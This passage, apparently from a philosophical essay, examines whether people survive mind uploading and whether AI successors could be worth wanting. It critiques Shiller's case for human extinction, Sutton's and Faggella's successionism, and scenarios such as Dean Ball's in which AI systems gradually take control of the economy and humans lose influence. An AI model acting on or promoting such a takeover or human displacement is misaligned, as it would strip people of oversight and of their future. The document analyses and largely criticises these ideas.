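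In *The Metaphysics of Transhumanism*, Olson (2022) questions whether transferring information alone could move a human being anywhere. He imagines two societies that own copies of a scan of Wittgenstein's brain, made shortly before his death. The British society wants a replica to question about his work, and would rather not put the man himself through it. The Austrian society wants Wittgenstein himself back, to attract foreign visitors. If uploading can move people, both projects should be possible, but the Austrians could do nothing differently from the British. Parfit would reply that the societies are arguing about words. Olson thinks there is plainly a difference between an original and a copy, so something has gone wrong. He also thinks the problem is deeper than this puzzle, which arises equally for a teleporter that rebuilds people in flesh.

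Brain-based materialism is the view that a person is essentially the material of her body and brain, and that thought cannot move to another substrate. The philosopher Susan Schneider describes it alongside rival views in Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), an extract from her book *Artificial You*. "Material" has to mean a brain that lasts while its matter is replaced, rather than particular atoms, because even neurons change all their molecules within a month, according to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whom the extract quotes. Coseru (2024), in *Artificial Minds and the Dilemma of Personal Identity*, suggests going further and treating organisms as processes, for which change is normal. But he has in mind processes that maintain and regulate themselves, and he doubts that a machine dependent on factories and power grids could do the same.

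Turner and Schneider imagine a shop in 2045 that sells a package called Merge, which moves a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. If brain-based materialism is true, Merge kills her. They don't commit to that view, and they recommend "metaphysical humility" about what persons are. For now, they advise people to prefer biological enhancements to chips that replace brain tissue. They reject the idea that the mind is software, arguing that a program is abstract, like an equation, whereas minds exist in time and cause things to happen. A defender of the idea could answer that a person is a *running* program, which does cause things to happen. But two machines running the same program run two separate processes, so on this answer copying a mind no longer looks like moving it.

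The table applies the three accounts to the six kinds of case.

| Kind of case | Further-fact view | Animalism | Brain-based materialism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual transformation | Nobody could tell | Survival while the organism lives | Survival while the biological brain lasts |
| Scan-and-copy uploading (original destroyed) | Nobody could tell; no reason to expect survival | Death | Death |
| Branching | At most one resulting being is the original | Survival only as the original organism | Survival only where the original brain is; unclear if surgeons divide it |
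| Merging of several minds | The merged being is at most one of the parties | Death, unless a party's own organism lives on | Death, unless a party's own brain lasts |
| Designed successor | Death | Death | Death |
| Imposed rewriting of values | Presumably survival | Survival | Survival |

On all three accounts, the victim of imposed rewriting probably survives, and on two of them scan-and-copy uploading is fatal. This is close to the reverse of Parfit's ranking. Animalists can also worry less about implants than brain-based materialists do. Weber notes in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* that, on the standard form of animalism, an organism does not need its own brain to survive. A patient could then survive the replacement of her entire brain, as long as the rest of her body stayed alive.

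### Weir's dilemma

Transhumanists who hope to live on in computers need survival to be very valuable and to be something a computer could provide. Weir argues that no single view of persons meets both needs. Transhumanists urge people to become posthuman so that they can put off death and enjoy a far better life. This appeals to people's ordinary, strong concern for their own future, which, if Parfit is right, makes sense only on the further-fact view. But when transhumanists explain how someone could survive uploading, they rely on reductionism. Weir quotes *The Transhumanist FAQ*, a statement by Humanity+, which presents it as widely accepted that a person survives if memories, values and similar patterns persist with the right causal continuity. Reductionism and the further-fact view cannot both be true, and Weir calls combining them "a kind of philosophical bait-and-switch".

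Weir considers three responses. A transhumanist could keep reductionism and explain why survival still matters greatly, as Sosa, Lewis and Johnston tried to do. Weir thinks those attempts fail, and that even a successful one would justify only a modest concern for survival, so an advertisement for "survival" in that sense would mislead most of its readers.

The transhumanist could instead accept the further-fact view and explain why we should expect the person in the computer to be the customer. Believers in an afterlife who hold this view can rely on God to get them there, but a transhumanist has to rely on engineers, who have no way to track souls. Weir thinks the transhumanist could be confident of surviving only if each change were as small as possible. This is sensible if people survive the small changes of ordinary life, but on the further-fact view nobody can check that either. Weir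 finds only one argument that might support larger changes, which is Chalmers's argument about replacing a brain bit by bit.

The last way to escape the dilemma is to stop offering survival as the reason to upload. Weir considers a version of transhumanism in which people upload because they value psychological or physical continuity for its own sake. This version is coherent, but he predicts that it would appeal to few people, and that those few would favour changes that alter them as little as possible, since these preserve the most continuity. It would be much less radical than transhumanism as its supporters usually present it.

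His evidence that few would be interested is mostly his own distaste for leaving digital replicas behind. He adds that many transhumanist writers probably share it, because they dwell so much on death. They may feel that way only because they have never distinguished survival from continuity. Karnofsky, who has distinguished the two, still welcomes copying. Even if few people were interested, that would not make the reason a bad one.

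The prediction about modest changes holds only if people care only about the strength of the continuities. Suppose someone values a future year by multiplying how good it is by how strongly it is connected to her present self. A change that halves the connection and triples the quality is then worth making, because 0.5 × 3 is more than 1. The formula is only an illustration, but any rule that gives enough weight to quality will allow some drastic changes. Weir's prediction does better in extreme cases. If the connection falls to zero, as it does for the schoolteacher after six hundred years, the product is zero however good the life is.

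People might also have reasons unconnected with continuity. Schneider mentions someone who thinks that selves are an illusion but wants to add more superintelligence to the universe, and hopes that her successor will be superintelligent. This person has no reason to keep the changes small. Weir leaves it to transhumanists to look for a better rationale than the one he discusses, so his claim is about people who upload for the sake of continuity.

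The dilemma also leaves out some people who value survival without believing in souls. An animalist, for example, thinks personal identity is a matter of biological continuity and may care a great deal about staying alive. She has to answer Parfit's arguments, which apply to brains as well as to uploads. If she can, she may consistently want to live a very long time as an enhanced organism, which *The Transhumanist FAQ* counts as one way of being posthuman. Weir sets that possibility aside to concentrate on replacing the nervous system. An animalist would reject scan-and-copy uploading even without his dilemma.

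### One per cent at a time

Chalmers offers an argument that does not depend on any particular theory of identity. Technicians replace one per cent of Dave's brain each month with a silicon circuit that does exactly the same job. If Dave(n) is the man after n months, the argument runs:

1. For every n from 0 to 99, Dave(n + 1) is the same person as Dave(n).
2. If a = b and b = c, then a = c.
3. So Dave(100), who has no biological brain left, is the same person as Dave(0).

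Anyone who rejects the first premise has to say that replacing one per cent of a brain can kill. Chalmers then makes the steps smaller, until the objector has to say the same of replacing a single neuron. If that were so, people might be dying every day without knowing it, since neurons die all the time. An objector could say instead that Dave dies by degrees. Chalmers replies that the ordinary replacement of matter in our brains might then be killing us by degrees too.

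Chalmers adds an argument from consciousness. If Dave's experience faded as the circuits went in, at some stage he would have lost, say, all experience of sound while still behaving normally and insisting that nothing had changed. If it vanished all at once, a single tiny component would have made the difference. Chalmers finds both possibilities very hard to believe, so he concludes that Dave stays fully conscious. A stream of consciousness that continues from each moment to the next is a single stream, which is very strong evidence of a single person.

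Chalmers then imagines speeding the process up. If Dave survives a replacement that takes years, it is hard to see why he would not survive one that takes hours, minutes or seconds. At the extreme, the technicians replace the whole brain at once. Chalmers admits that this extreme case might be different, because the argument for continuous consciousness gets weaker as the pieces get larger, but he sees no obvious difference in principle.

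He also gives an opposing argument. When Dave's biological body survives a scan, the digital Dave seems to be somebody else. Destroying the biological body doesn't change the digital Dave, so he seems to be somebody else in that case too, and destructive uploading kills. Schneider takes an example from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, lies in a scanner and looks forward to waking up in an android body. Then the doctor tells him he can get up, and he realises he is still the man with the tumour.

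One reply is that Dave is whichever later being continues him most closely, so he becomes the digital Dave only if the biological one is gone. Olson objects that whether the same transfer of information moved a person would then depend on whether the technicians happened to damage her brain while collecting it. It would be worse to say that a person never survives branching, because a harmless scan would then end her life as soon as someone ran the file. For all anyone knows, Martians could be doing this to a reader now, and he would cease to exist without anybody noticing. Chalmers thinks the optimist does best to adopt Parfit's view that the original stands in the relation that matters to both Daves, but this doesn't help someone who will accept nothing less than identity.

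Weir's own objection starts from his belief that he could survive having one per cent of his brain replaced with a Lego brick, since otherwise fairly common head injuries might be killing people unnoticed. It does not follow that he could survive with a brain made entirely of Lego. Chalmers's circuits, unlike Lego, do the work of the neurons they replace, but Weir replies that this helps only if preserving the function preserves the person, which is what Chalmers set out to prove. The objection defeats the inference from surviving everyday neural death to surviving a complete replacement, but not the argument from consciousness, because a brain with enough Lego in it would stop producing consciousness.

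Weir reports two objections by Joseph Corabi and Schneider to the rest of Chalmers's argument. Chalmers expects that people whose friends and relatives had gone through gradual uploading would come to regard it as survival. Corabi and Schneider reply that people would react the same way to a replica they could not tell apart from the original. They also find the word "continuous" ambiguous. If it means only that there is experience at every moment, the early experiences could belong to Dave and the later ones to a new mind that has taken his place. If it means that all the experiences belong to one person, Chalmers has assumed his conclusion. This is a serious problem for anyone who holds the further-fact view, since an unbroken stream of experience does not show whose experience it is. Someone who thinks that a person simply is a continuing stream of experience can accept Chalmers's argument,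 but its conclusion then depends mostly on her theory of persons.

### Whether speed and distance matter

Many people who would refuse a scan-and-copy upload would accept gradual replacement of their neurons. *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (Wiley and Koene, 2016) argues that this preference has no basis. Wiley and Koene imagine that both methods produce the same artificial brain, atom for atom, and connect the two methods through an intermediate case in which devices replace every neuron at the same instant.

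Scan-and-copy differs from instant replacement mainly in where the new brain appears. But even a device that replaces a neuron inside the skull sits a few microns away from it. As Weber reconstructs the argument, a move of microns and a move of light-years differ only in degree, and it would be arbitrary to pick a number of centimetres beyond which a person doesn't survive. Instant replacement differs from gradual replacement only in speed. At a thousand neurons a second, the gradual method takes about a thousand days, and technicians could go a little faster each time until they replaced the whole brain at once. No particular speed looks like the point where the person would stop surviving. Wiley and Koene conclude that a person survives all three procedures or none of them. They also deny that the surviving-original argument counts against scan-and-copy alone, because in-place replacement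 could also leave the original brain intact.

Weber defends the ordinary preference for replacing a brain gradually rather than all at once. If a garage replaces a car's parts over several years, the owner still has the same car, but if it discards every part and builds the same model from new ones, she has a new car. Weber argues that a lasting object causes its own later states, and that new parts contribute to this only after the object has incorporated them, which takes time. In his example, an object has 100 parts, and a new part takes three units of time to become an old one. After ten units, replacing one part per unit leaves 97 parts that count as old, replacing five per unit leaves 85, and replacing ten per unit leaves 70. Replacing all the parts at once leaves none. On this view, gradual replacement slowly turns one brain into silicon, while instant replacement and scan-and-copy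 destroy a brain and supply another.

This is a reason for the ordinary preference, but not a decisive one. The three units are a stipulation. A silicon neuron does the work of the neuron it replaces from the first moment, so Weber needs to explain why it should count as a newcomer for any length of time. He accepts that at borderline speeds it is unclear whether the patient survives, and Williams's complaint applies to a patient who is told that her procedure will run at one of those speeds. Weber also has to assume that a brain can turn into silicon and remain the same brain, which brain-based materialists deny. For them, Wiley and Koene's equivalence is a reason to refuse both procedures.

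Chalmers does not think the arguments settle the matter. He leans towards optimism, but he would hesitate before destructive uploading and calls gradual replacement the safest form.

### Admiring an outcome without surviving into it

Someone who thinks that nothing makes up for not surviving can still admire a world of uploads. She may think their lives are excellent, be glad that they remember her century, and even want one of them to have her memories. Chalmers says that if he died, the survival of an exact twin might be some consolation to him, though much worse for him than surviving. Olson asks in his 2022 essay whether uploading might serve our interests just as well even if it could not move us into a computer. Someone who thinks only survival will do would say no, because our interests include being alive in that future.

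A clinic cannot honestly sell uploading as survival if the upload is a new person. Schneider says that if the salesman in *Mindscan* had admitted that the android would be someone else, only people who wanted a replacement for themselves would have signed up. If uploads are new people, a programme that scanned and copied all of the 150,000 people who die each day, by Bostrom's count, would prevent none of those deaths, though it would add as many new people to the world.

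A dying patient gives up very little by entering the scanner, and she may reasonably pay for an upload as she might pay for a scholarship in her name. A healthy person gives up far more. Turner and Schneider say that knowingly trading away an essential property would be "tantamount to suicide", even for someone who longs for superintelligence. If she enters the scanner forty years before she would have died, she loses those forty years, and the upload's thousand good years do not make up for them, because somebody else will live them.

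## The view that good successors can be worth wanting for their own sake

Even if an upload is somebody else, the thousand good years it lives are still good. A person can want those years to happen without expecting to live them, just as she can want the next century to be peaceful. To set aside doubts about whether she survives, suppose that a healthy patient with forty good years left gives up her place to a designed successor who has none of her memories and will live for a thousand years, each as good as one of hers.

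| Outcome | Good years for the patient | Good years in total |
|---|---|---|
| The patient lives on | 40 | 40 |
| One successor takes her place | 0 | 1,000 |
| A thousand successors take her place | 0 | 1,000,000 |

The middle column measures prudential value and the right-hand column impersonal value. The last outcome is by far the best impersonally, but it is a total loss for the patient, because she gives up everything she had left and no number of successors gives any of it back. Adding up years across different lives is controversial, but the difference between the two rankings does not depend on it, since anyone who thinks it better for the world to contain the successors' lives than hers will reach the same impersonal ranking.

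Some theories of welfare complicate the middle column because they hold that it is good for a person when her desires come true, even after her death. On these theories, a patient who badly wanted the successor to exist would benefit from its existence. But a mother who dies saving her child also gets what she most wants, and we still think she has made a sacrifice, so a person can lose something even when she gets the outcome she wanted.

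The patient might have several reasons to make way for successors. She may think that their lives are good in themselves, whoever they are. She may feel attached to them because they carry on her work, her values or her culture, as children and students do. Or she may doubt that she has a lasting self to lose. People who welcome AI successors often mix these reasons together, though attachment, unlike the first reason, supports only successors that inherit something.

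### Shiller's argument for replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, relies on the value of the successors' lives. His argument runs as follows:

1. People will be able to build artificial minds that match natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness, love and creativity.
2. It will be fairly easy to leave out human defects such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy, so these minds could live much better lives than ours.
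3. Where we can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at comparatively low cost to ourselves, we should do so, even if this changes who will exist.
4. Effort, land, energy and raw materials are limited, and they would do more good supporting artificial lives than human ones.
5. Humanity could die out at low cost to the people alive at the time.
6. So, once such minds are possible, we should bring about the extinction of the human race and devote its resources to them.

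Shiller rules out force and suicide, so Bostrom's objection to mass replacement does not apply to his proposal. He imagines each generation being much smaller than the last, or one generation having artificial children instead of human ones. He concludes only that replacement would be the "good and decent thing" for the species to do. He does not claim that anyone who refuses does wrong, and he thinks a right to reproductive autonomy may leave the choice with each person.

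Shiller takes the first two premises for granted and defends the third, which he calls the Future Beneficence Principle. He starts from a principle that few people reject, that we should not benefit ourselves in ways that do far greater harm to future generations. But our choices affect who is born. If a country burns all its coal, most of the people who suffer for it a century later would never have existed under a different policy, so the policy has not made them worse off. If burning the coal is still wrong, the reason must be that it leads to a future with lower well-being, whoever lives in it. It is then hard to see why we should avoid the worse of two futures but have no reason to choose the better. Shiller adds that most large policies do some harm in the far future, so we could hardly do anything if only the harms counted.

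This defence works well for a choice between two populations of the same size, since somebody will exist either way. It gives less support to creating extra beings, which Shiller needs to justify when he answers people who would rather improve humans than replace them. He expects building new minds to be easier than repairing old ones, because human bodies did not evolve to be easy to fix. He adds that even perfected humans would need farmland and living space, so the same resources could support more artificial minds. But if perfected humans lived just as well, the main advantage of artificial minds would be that there could be more of them. Someone who wants whoever exists to live well, but sees no need to add more happy beings, would have no reason to prefer the artificial minds.

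Shiller also considers the suggestion that human imperfections give life depth. He grants that overcoming obstacles can make a life better, but doubts that we happen to have the ideal number of them. Nobody teaches their children to manage money badly so that becoming solvent later will mean more. If some failings do help, designers could include them. He replies to those who value humans for the sake of diversity that artificial minds could differ from one another far more than people do, and that a few small human communities could remain if the species is worth preserving. This last concession gives up the extinction that his thesis calls for, leaving an argument for a much smaller human population.

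### Successors without experiences

The first premise may be false, and we might not find out until it is too late. In a passage that Hughes quotes in *Transhumanism and Personal Identity* (2013), Bostrom imagines an advanced civilisation full of complex and intelligent structures, none of them conscious, and calls it "an uninhabited society". Such successors would score nothing in the right-hand column of the table. The cosmologist Martin Rees is willing to make way for successors on the condition that they are conscious, as the title of Daniel Faggella's interview with him, *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, indicates. Shiller calls doubt about artificial consciousness very reasonable, especially doubt that we could ever detect it. He points out that this doubt does not affect the moral question, since better knowledge of minds might one day remove it.

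Until we know whether the successors would be conscious, that doubt should affect what people do. Suppose their future would be ten times as good as a human one if they were conscious, and worth nothing if they were not. Going by expected value alone, replacement is better if the chance of consciousness is above one in ten. But this calculation leaves out the option of waiting. Humanity could study the question first and still choose to be replaced later, whereas nobody would be left to correct a replacement that turned out to be a mistake.

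Conscious successors might also fare badly. Shiller's second premise is about what builders *could* do, but what they will do depends on what they want. A company that builds minds to work for it has reason to give them stamina and obedience, whether or not these make for a good life. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit objects that advocates often defend the modest claim that some form of succession might be desirable one day, then act as if they had shown that the forms likely to happen by default are good. Shiller's argument supports only the modest claim, because he assumes designers are able and willing to make the successors' lives excellent.

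### What the last generation would lose

Shiller thinks the last humans need not feel lonely or despairing, since they would have one another and their artificial offspring. Scheffler (2012) gives a reason to expect them to fare much worse in *The Afterlife*, the lectures that became his book *Death and the Afterlife*. By "afterlife" he means that other people go on living after one's own death. In his doomsday case, as retold in the London Review of Books' *After the Meteor Strike*, you learn that a meteor will destroy all human life thirty days after you die of natural causes. The meteor would not shorten your life, yet Scheffler expects that much of what you do would stop seeming worthwhile.

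Scheffler's second case comes from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which all humans have become infertile but, as in his first case, nobody dies early. According to MIT OpenCourseWare course notes (2019), James's characters become depressed and lose interest even in food, sex, art and nature. Scheffler thinks real people might react similarly. Bioethics Today's *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values* lists many pursuits that he thinks depend on people living after us. These include medical research, political reform and building things that last, and, more tentatively, music, philosophy and the pleasures of eating.

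People know they will die, and most find their lives meaningful anyway. Scheffler expects that they would despair at humanity's end, and the course notes from Pomona College stress this contrast. If he is right, many ordinary people already care about a future they will not live to see, and their present projects depend on it. This is a reason to want successors, and it requires no theory of personal identity.

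Scheffler's evidence is mostly a prediction about how people would feel, backed by a novel. In comments published with the lectures, Susan Wolf and Harry Frankfurt doubted that so much would lose its point, and Frankfurt thought that whatever people value for its own sake could still matter to them. Even on a cautious reading, though, Scheffler's cases challenge Shiller's fifth premise. A gradual petering out differs from the infertility case only in that people choose it and have artificial minds for company. The loss to them is small only if those minds can carry on what they care about.

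### Successors as heirs

Scheffler observes that people who belong to a tradition can think of themselves as custodians who look after something valuable and pass it on. They could pass some of it to artificial minds. A mathematician who leaves a conjecture unproved may not mind whether her successors are biological or artificial, as long as they want to know the answer. But if a doctor is working on a childhood cancer and there are no more children, nobody needs the cure, and a successor that finished the research would only be satisfying its curiosity. A Welsh poet's case might fall somewhere between these two, depending on whether the successors would speak Welsh to each other or only store it.

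The roboticist Hans Moravec expected an inheritance of this kind. In *Mind Children* (1988) he foresaw a "postbiological" world in which humanity's "own artificial progeny" had taken its place, and he did not regard this as oblivion. He told the journalist Charles Platt that people live just long enough to start figuring things out before their brains deteriorate. This complaint makes most sense for someone who mainly wants the figuring out to continue. Moravec also expected the robots to love us, according to Platt, and wondered whether anyone wanted more millennia of "the same old human soap opera". People who do want that have less reason to welcome the successors he described.

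In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, published on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson argues that AIs are literally our descendants. In the general theory of Darwinian selection, he says, a descendant is any later thing that resembles an earlier one because the earlier one helped to cause it. Human evolution has long worked mainly through culture, and AIs are absorbing as much of our culture as they can. Evolved creatures tend to be wary of rivals but indulgent towards descendants, even very different ones, so he thinks we should see AIs as descendants rather than rivals.

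Hanson accepts that, by the same definition, pebbles kicked down a slope are descendants of the kick. Being a descendant therefore can't in itself be a reason to care about something, and one of his readers objects that he never explains why we should *care* about having descendants of this sort. Hanson does say that the descendants that most deserve indulgence are those that inherit more of our features, need our support, do least harm to other descendants and seem likely to spread. An AI that displaced human children would do poorly on the test of harm to other descendants.

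Attachment also gives people a reason to refuse to be replaced. In *Why I am not a successionist*, a writer whose commenters call her Nina says she would never let anyone kill or sterilise her family to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people. She admits that it would be hard to justify defining value in a way that required biological humans. But she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her own relatives, and objects that a philosophy of replacement does not allow this preference at all. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, argue less personally that humans collectively have an absolute intrinsic value that we should preserve. They turn to successors only if some other disaster is about to end humanity, as a way to hand that value down.

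Shiller would attribute Nina's preference to bias, like favouring one's own sex or race. The comparison is unfair to her, since hardly anyone thinks a mother is prejudiced because she would not trade her son for a more gifted boy. But her example fits only part of his proposal. If people have artificial children instead of human ones, nobody loses an existing relative. They do lose the prospect of human grandchildren and a human future, but it is less clear how much weight this deserves against very large benefits to others. Nina accepts gradual change, however far it goes, if each generation comes from the last and endorses what it is becoming. She compares this to the evolution of humans from apes, and contrasts it with a story in which apes breed llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the apes and take over the planet.

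### Hughes on having no self to lose

The sociologist James Hughes goes further than anyone in the argument so far by denying that the patient has a lasting self to regret losing. His 2013 essay follows David Hume, who thought a self was only a bundle of constantly changing perceptions. Like Parfit, Hughes cites split-brain patients, whose two hemispheres can pursue conflicting goals. He also cites work by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues, in which people's memories of an experience bore little relation to how it had felt from moment to moment. Hughes concludes that the self is a useful fiction that the brain creates.

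Hughes draws on Parfit to argue that as our connectedness to our own future selves fades, our interest in other people's futures should grow by comparison. Eventually someone would do better to act for the good of all eighty-year-olds than for the one who will inherit her body. Critics object that a person will always resemble her own future self more closely than other people's. Hughes thinks technology could change that, since a few centuries of enhancement might leave little resemblance, while shared memories could create it between strangers. In a longer version of the essay, *Contradictions of the Enlightenment* (2011), he considers Susan Schneider's question of whether someone who enhances herself is merely planning for the well-being of her closest continuer, the later being who is most like her. He replies that we do this all the time. He finds the thought "liberatory and joyful"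 and says that it first drew him to Buddhism.

If Hughes is right, the table should not have a middle column, because no lasting patient exists to lose forty years. Only the good years themselves count. Hughes's view removes an obstacle to arguing that the successors' lives are good and that people should create them, but those claims still need an argument like Shiller's.

Hughes's evidence is also weaker than his conclusion. A split-brain patient shows that a mind can lack unity, and a misremembered operation shows that memory is unreliable, but neither shows that nobody went through the operation. Hughes borrows Parfit's comparison of a person to England, but a nation is not a fiction just because it consists of simpler facts. An invasion could destroy England, and people could reasonably fight to prevent that.

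Hughes sees that his view causes trouble for politics, because liberty and equality seem to require individuals who have them. He admits he cannot say what a political system without selves would look like, and suggests that society might do better to keep treating people as lasting individuals even if they are not. He applies the same doubt to the species, writing that if there is no real humanity either, we have to ask whether we want to pretend that there is, and for what purpose. Someone who likes being part of humanity may answer that she does want to pretend, and nothing in Hughes's argument makes that answer wrong.

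### Sutton, Faggella and why the idea spreads

Recent advocates tend to combine these reasons with a claim about where history is going. In September 2025 Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training machines by reward), told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession to AI or to augmented humans is inevitable. He argued that no government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. Sutton sees this as a great transition in the universe, from things that copy themselves without understanding how they work to things that intelligent beings design. It seems to him that we can choose whether to regard AIs as our offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified.

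Patel accepts the four steps but is not reassured by them. He points out that the Nazis were human, and that nobody would gladly hand power to a generation of them just because they were kin. He would rather treat AIs as parents treat children, making sure they have decent values without planning their lives. Sutton doubts that there are universal values to teach, though he agrees that any change should be voluntary. That condition is hard to reconcile with his first step, because if nobody can decide how the world should go, nobody can ensure that people will have a say in being replaced. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz rejects the assumption that humans will always be unable to coordinate. Even a sound argument that succession is inevitable would not show that it is good, just as the certainty of death does not show that dying is good.

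Faggella, an AI market researcher, appeals more directly to value. *The people who want AI to replace humanity* (Samuel, 2026) reports on an invitation-only symposium that Faggella organised in New York about creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. He compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch currently carrying it. He suggested that we should let AI carry the flame if it can carry it much further and have experiences better than any we can imagine. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Not everyone agreed, and the former congressman Brad Carson said he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing. Because one torch can light another without going out, Faggella's comparison supports creating such minds more than it supports giving way to them.

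Kulveit is mainly interested in why people find such arguments attractive, rather than whether they are sound. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, and they build it anyway. They also want to think of themselves as good people, to be on the winning side of history, and to believe that progress makes life better. Becoming obsolete is a sad prospect, and extinction is a dreadful one. A story in which AI is humanity's rightful heir eases all of these tensions, because it lets the builders see themselves as heroes and see human obsolescence or extinction as an achievement. Kulveit expects a story like this to spread whether or not it is true, and hopes that people who notice its appeal will be more careful.

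The explanation is plausible, but Kulveit offers no measurements, and explaining why people hold a view doesn't show that the view is wrong. The belief that humans are irreplaceable is comforting too, and people might hold it for equally bad reasons. Still, the explanation gives someone who works on AI a reason to recheck an argument that happens to justify her job. Kulveit also objects directly that humans could become much wiser, individually and together, and that a decision about handing over the world would be better left to those wiser people. Joe Carlsmith, who has written on the philosophical foundations of value, reaches a similar position in Faggella's interview *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the "Successor"*.

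### Making way and being displaced

A woman near the end of a very long life might turn down another century so that her share of energy could support a new mind. If she understands the choice and nobody has pressured her, the century is hers to give up. We might admire her or think her mistaken, but she wrongs no one, except perhaps people who have a claim on her. Her willingness does not entitle her to make the same choice for her neighbour, who may badly want the extra century and whose loss would be just as great however magnificent the successor was.

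A species cannot choose to make way as one person can, because it has no single will. Shiller's restrictions account for this, and so they probably prevent the outcome he recommends. Suppose that 99 percent of people chose to have artificial children or none. The remaining 1 percent would still number about eighty million, and they could go on having human children for as long as they liked. Extinction would require everyone to agree, generation after generation, or someone to stop the dissenters. Kulveit thinks the main ways to bring about succession are force and trickery, because most people want their children to inherit the future.

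AI could also displace humans without anyone having judged it a worthy successor. In Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus*, Dean Ball imagines companies whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than any human. If people only slow a business down, its owners have a strong incentive to hand control to the AI, and competition spreads the change through the economy. Humans might then do very well, or gradually lose any influence over what happens to them. The arguments for good successors apply to this scenario only if the machines happen to turn out well.

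Losing control is also different from ceasing to exist, and Scott Alexander separates the two in Astral Codex Ten's *Against Against Handover*. He rejects "true successionism", which he defines as the view that AIs should take over even if they kill humans or override their interests. He describes "handoverism" as the view that humans should put their own interests first, but that AIs in positions of power might serve those interests better than human politicians do. He asks readers to imagine an honest, wise and selfless AI running for president against the usual candidates. Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, regards handover as a bad plan, though he knows of no better one apart from not building superintelligent AIs. Alexander's reason for handover is what it would do for living people, so it gives them no reason to die out.

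A writer for Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, suggests a deal in which present human values govern the surrounding region of space and more distant regions are used to produce as much value as possible. One commenter on Nina's essay proposes a border at a billion light years. Another thinks we could reach only about ten billion light years in any direction, which would make the human region roughly a thousandth of the available volume. These figures are guesses, but they are relevant to Shiller's fourth premise, which he supports by considering the limited resources of a single planet. If successors could use the rest of the reachable universe, they would give up about a tenth of one per cent of what they might otherwise have by sparing humanity.

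## How much change a person's interests can follow

No successor replaces the schoolteacher at any point in her six hundred years of improvements. Suppose the superintelligence promises her in advance a magnificent last century. If prudential concern follows the unbroken chain of continuity, a year of that century counts as much for her as an equally good year at seventy-one. If it follows the direct links, none of which will be left by then, the promise gives her hardly any self-interested reason to act.

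Both answers have awkward results. On the continuity view, a person can gradually lose every memory and aim she has and keep her full stake in the future, but she would have no stake left if she lost them all in one night. It is odd for so much to depend on speed. On the connectedness view, a student has less reason to save for her old age than for next year, even if the money would do her equal good at both times. Most people would call it imprudent to favor next year for that reason.

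The difference affects only some decisions. At four hundred, the teacher will be closely connected to herself at four hundred and ten, so on either view she will have good reason to want the next decade. The views differ on choices where she must give something up now for a benefit much later, such as accepting a risk of death at seventy in exchange for many extra centuries.

### McMahan's time-relative interests

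In *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan defends a version of the connectedness view. He holds that the strength of a person's interest in a future benefit depends on how large the benefit will be and on how closely she is related now to her future self who receives it. The relations that count are psychological connectedness, psychological continuity and continuity of consciousness, by which he means that the same brain keeps its capacity for experience. These relations normally weaken over time, so her interest in a holiday next summer is usually stronger than her interest in an equally good holiday in thirty years.

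*Acquired Tastes and Necessary Interests* (2019) describes his case of The Cure, which tests this against the idea that identity is enough. A patient can have five more happy years as he is, or take a treatment that greatly extends his life but immediately replaces his memories, personality and values. The case stipulates that he remains numerically the same person. Suppose the treatment gives him fifty years, his relation to the man who will live them is one-twentieth of full strength, and we simply multiply the two. The fifty years then count for 2.5, so he does better to keep the five. Someone who thinks survival is all that matters would have to call this choice foolish.

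McMahan also argues that counting only the years lost gives the wrong answer about when death is worst. By that measure, the death of a fetus is a greater misfortune than the death of a twelve-year-old, which hardly anyone believes. More than a quarter of pregnancies end in miscarriage within twenty weeks, and he points out that even most opponents of abortion do not react to these deaths as they would to a twelve-year-old's. On his account, the fetus has at most a weak interest in the life of the adult it would have become, because it has little or no connection to that adult. Someone could explain the same reactions by denying that a fetus is already the person who would have lived the lost years. That explanation is not available in the Cure, so the Cure is better evidence about adults.

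Pain is different. Like Williams, McMahan thinks a person would be right to fear torture even if a process first erased her entire psychology, leaving only continuity of consciousness to connect her to the person in pain. But he thinks this connection justifies much less concern, if any, about future benefits or about the distant future. A critic may ask why the same connection should justify so much more concern about suffering than about joy. One possible answer is that pain needs only a subject who can feel it, while most good things need someone with particular tastes and attachments.

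McMahan would not extend this to scan-and-copy uploading. Unlike Parfit, he requires the earlier and later mental states to belong to the same functioning brain matter, and he says he would have no self-interested concern about the future if a perfect replica immediately replaced him. His account does apply to the teacher who keeps her brain while her mind changes.

A person's choices affect which interests she will have. *Acquired Tastes and Necessary Interests* observes that if the patient refuses The Cure, there are no time-relative interests that the treatment would have served. If he accepts it, there will be a man with a strong interest in the years it gave him. McMahan's theory can measure the patient's interests at the moment of choice, but it needs a further argument to show that those are the ones he should act on.

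### Williams's dilemma about endless life

In "The Makropulos Case" (1973), Bernard Williams argued that a person could not want to live forever even if she kept her health. His example was Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek, who drank an elixir of life in the sixteenth century and has been forty-two for three hundred years. Everything has become dull to her, and in the end she refuses another dose and dies. Williams did not blame her boredom on temperament alone. If her character stays fixed, everything that could mean something to a woman like her will eventually have happened already.

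Williams relied on a distinction between two kinds of desire. Some desires depend on the assumption that we will be alive, such as wanting to be warm this winter. Others give us a reason to stay alive, such as wanting to finish a book or see a child grow up, and Williams called these categorical desires. Someone whose character never changes may run out of them. If her character does change, she can acquire new ones, but Williams wanted any future he hoped for to be his own and to be suitably related to the aims that now make him want to go on living. A person who lives through a long series of characters may meet the first condition but not the second.

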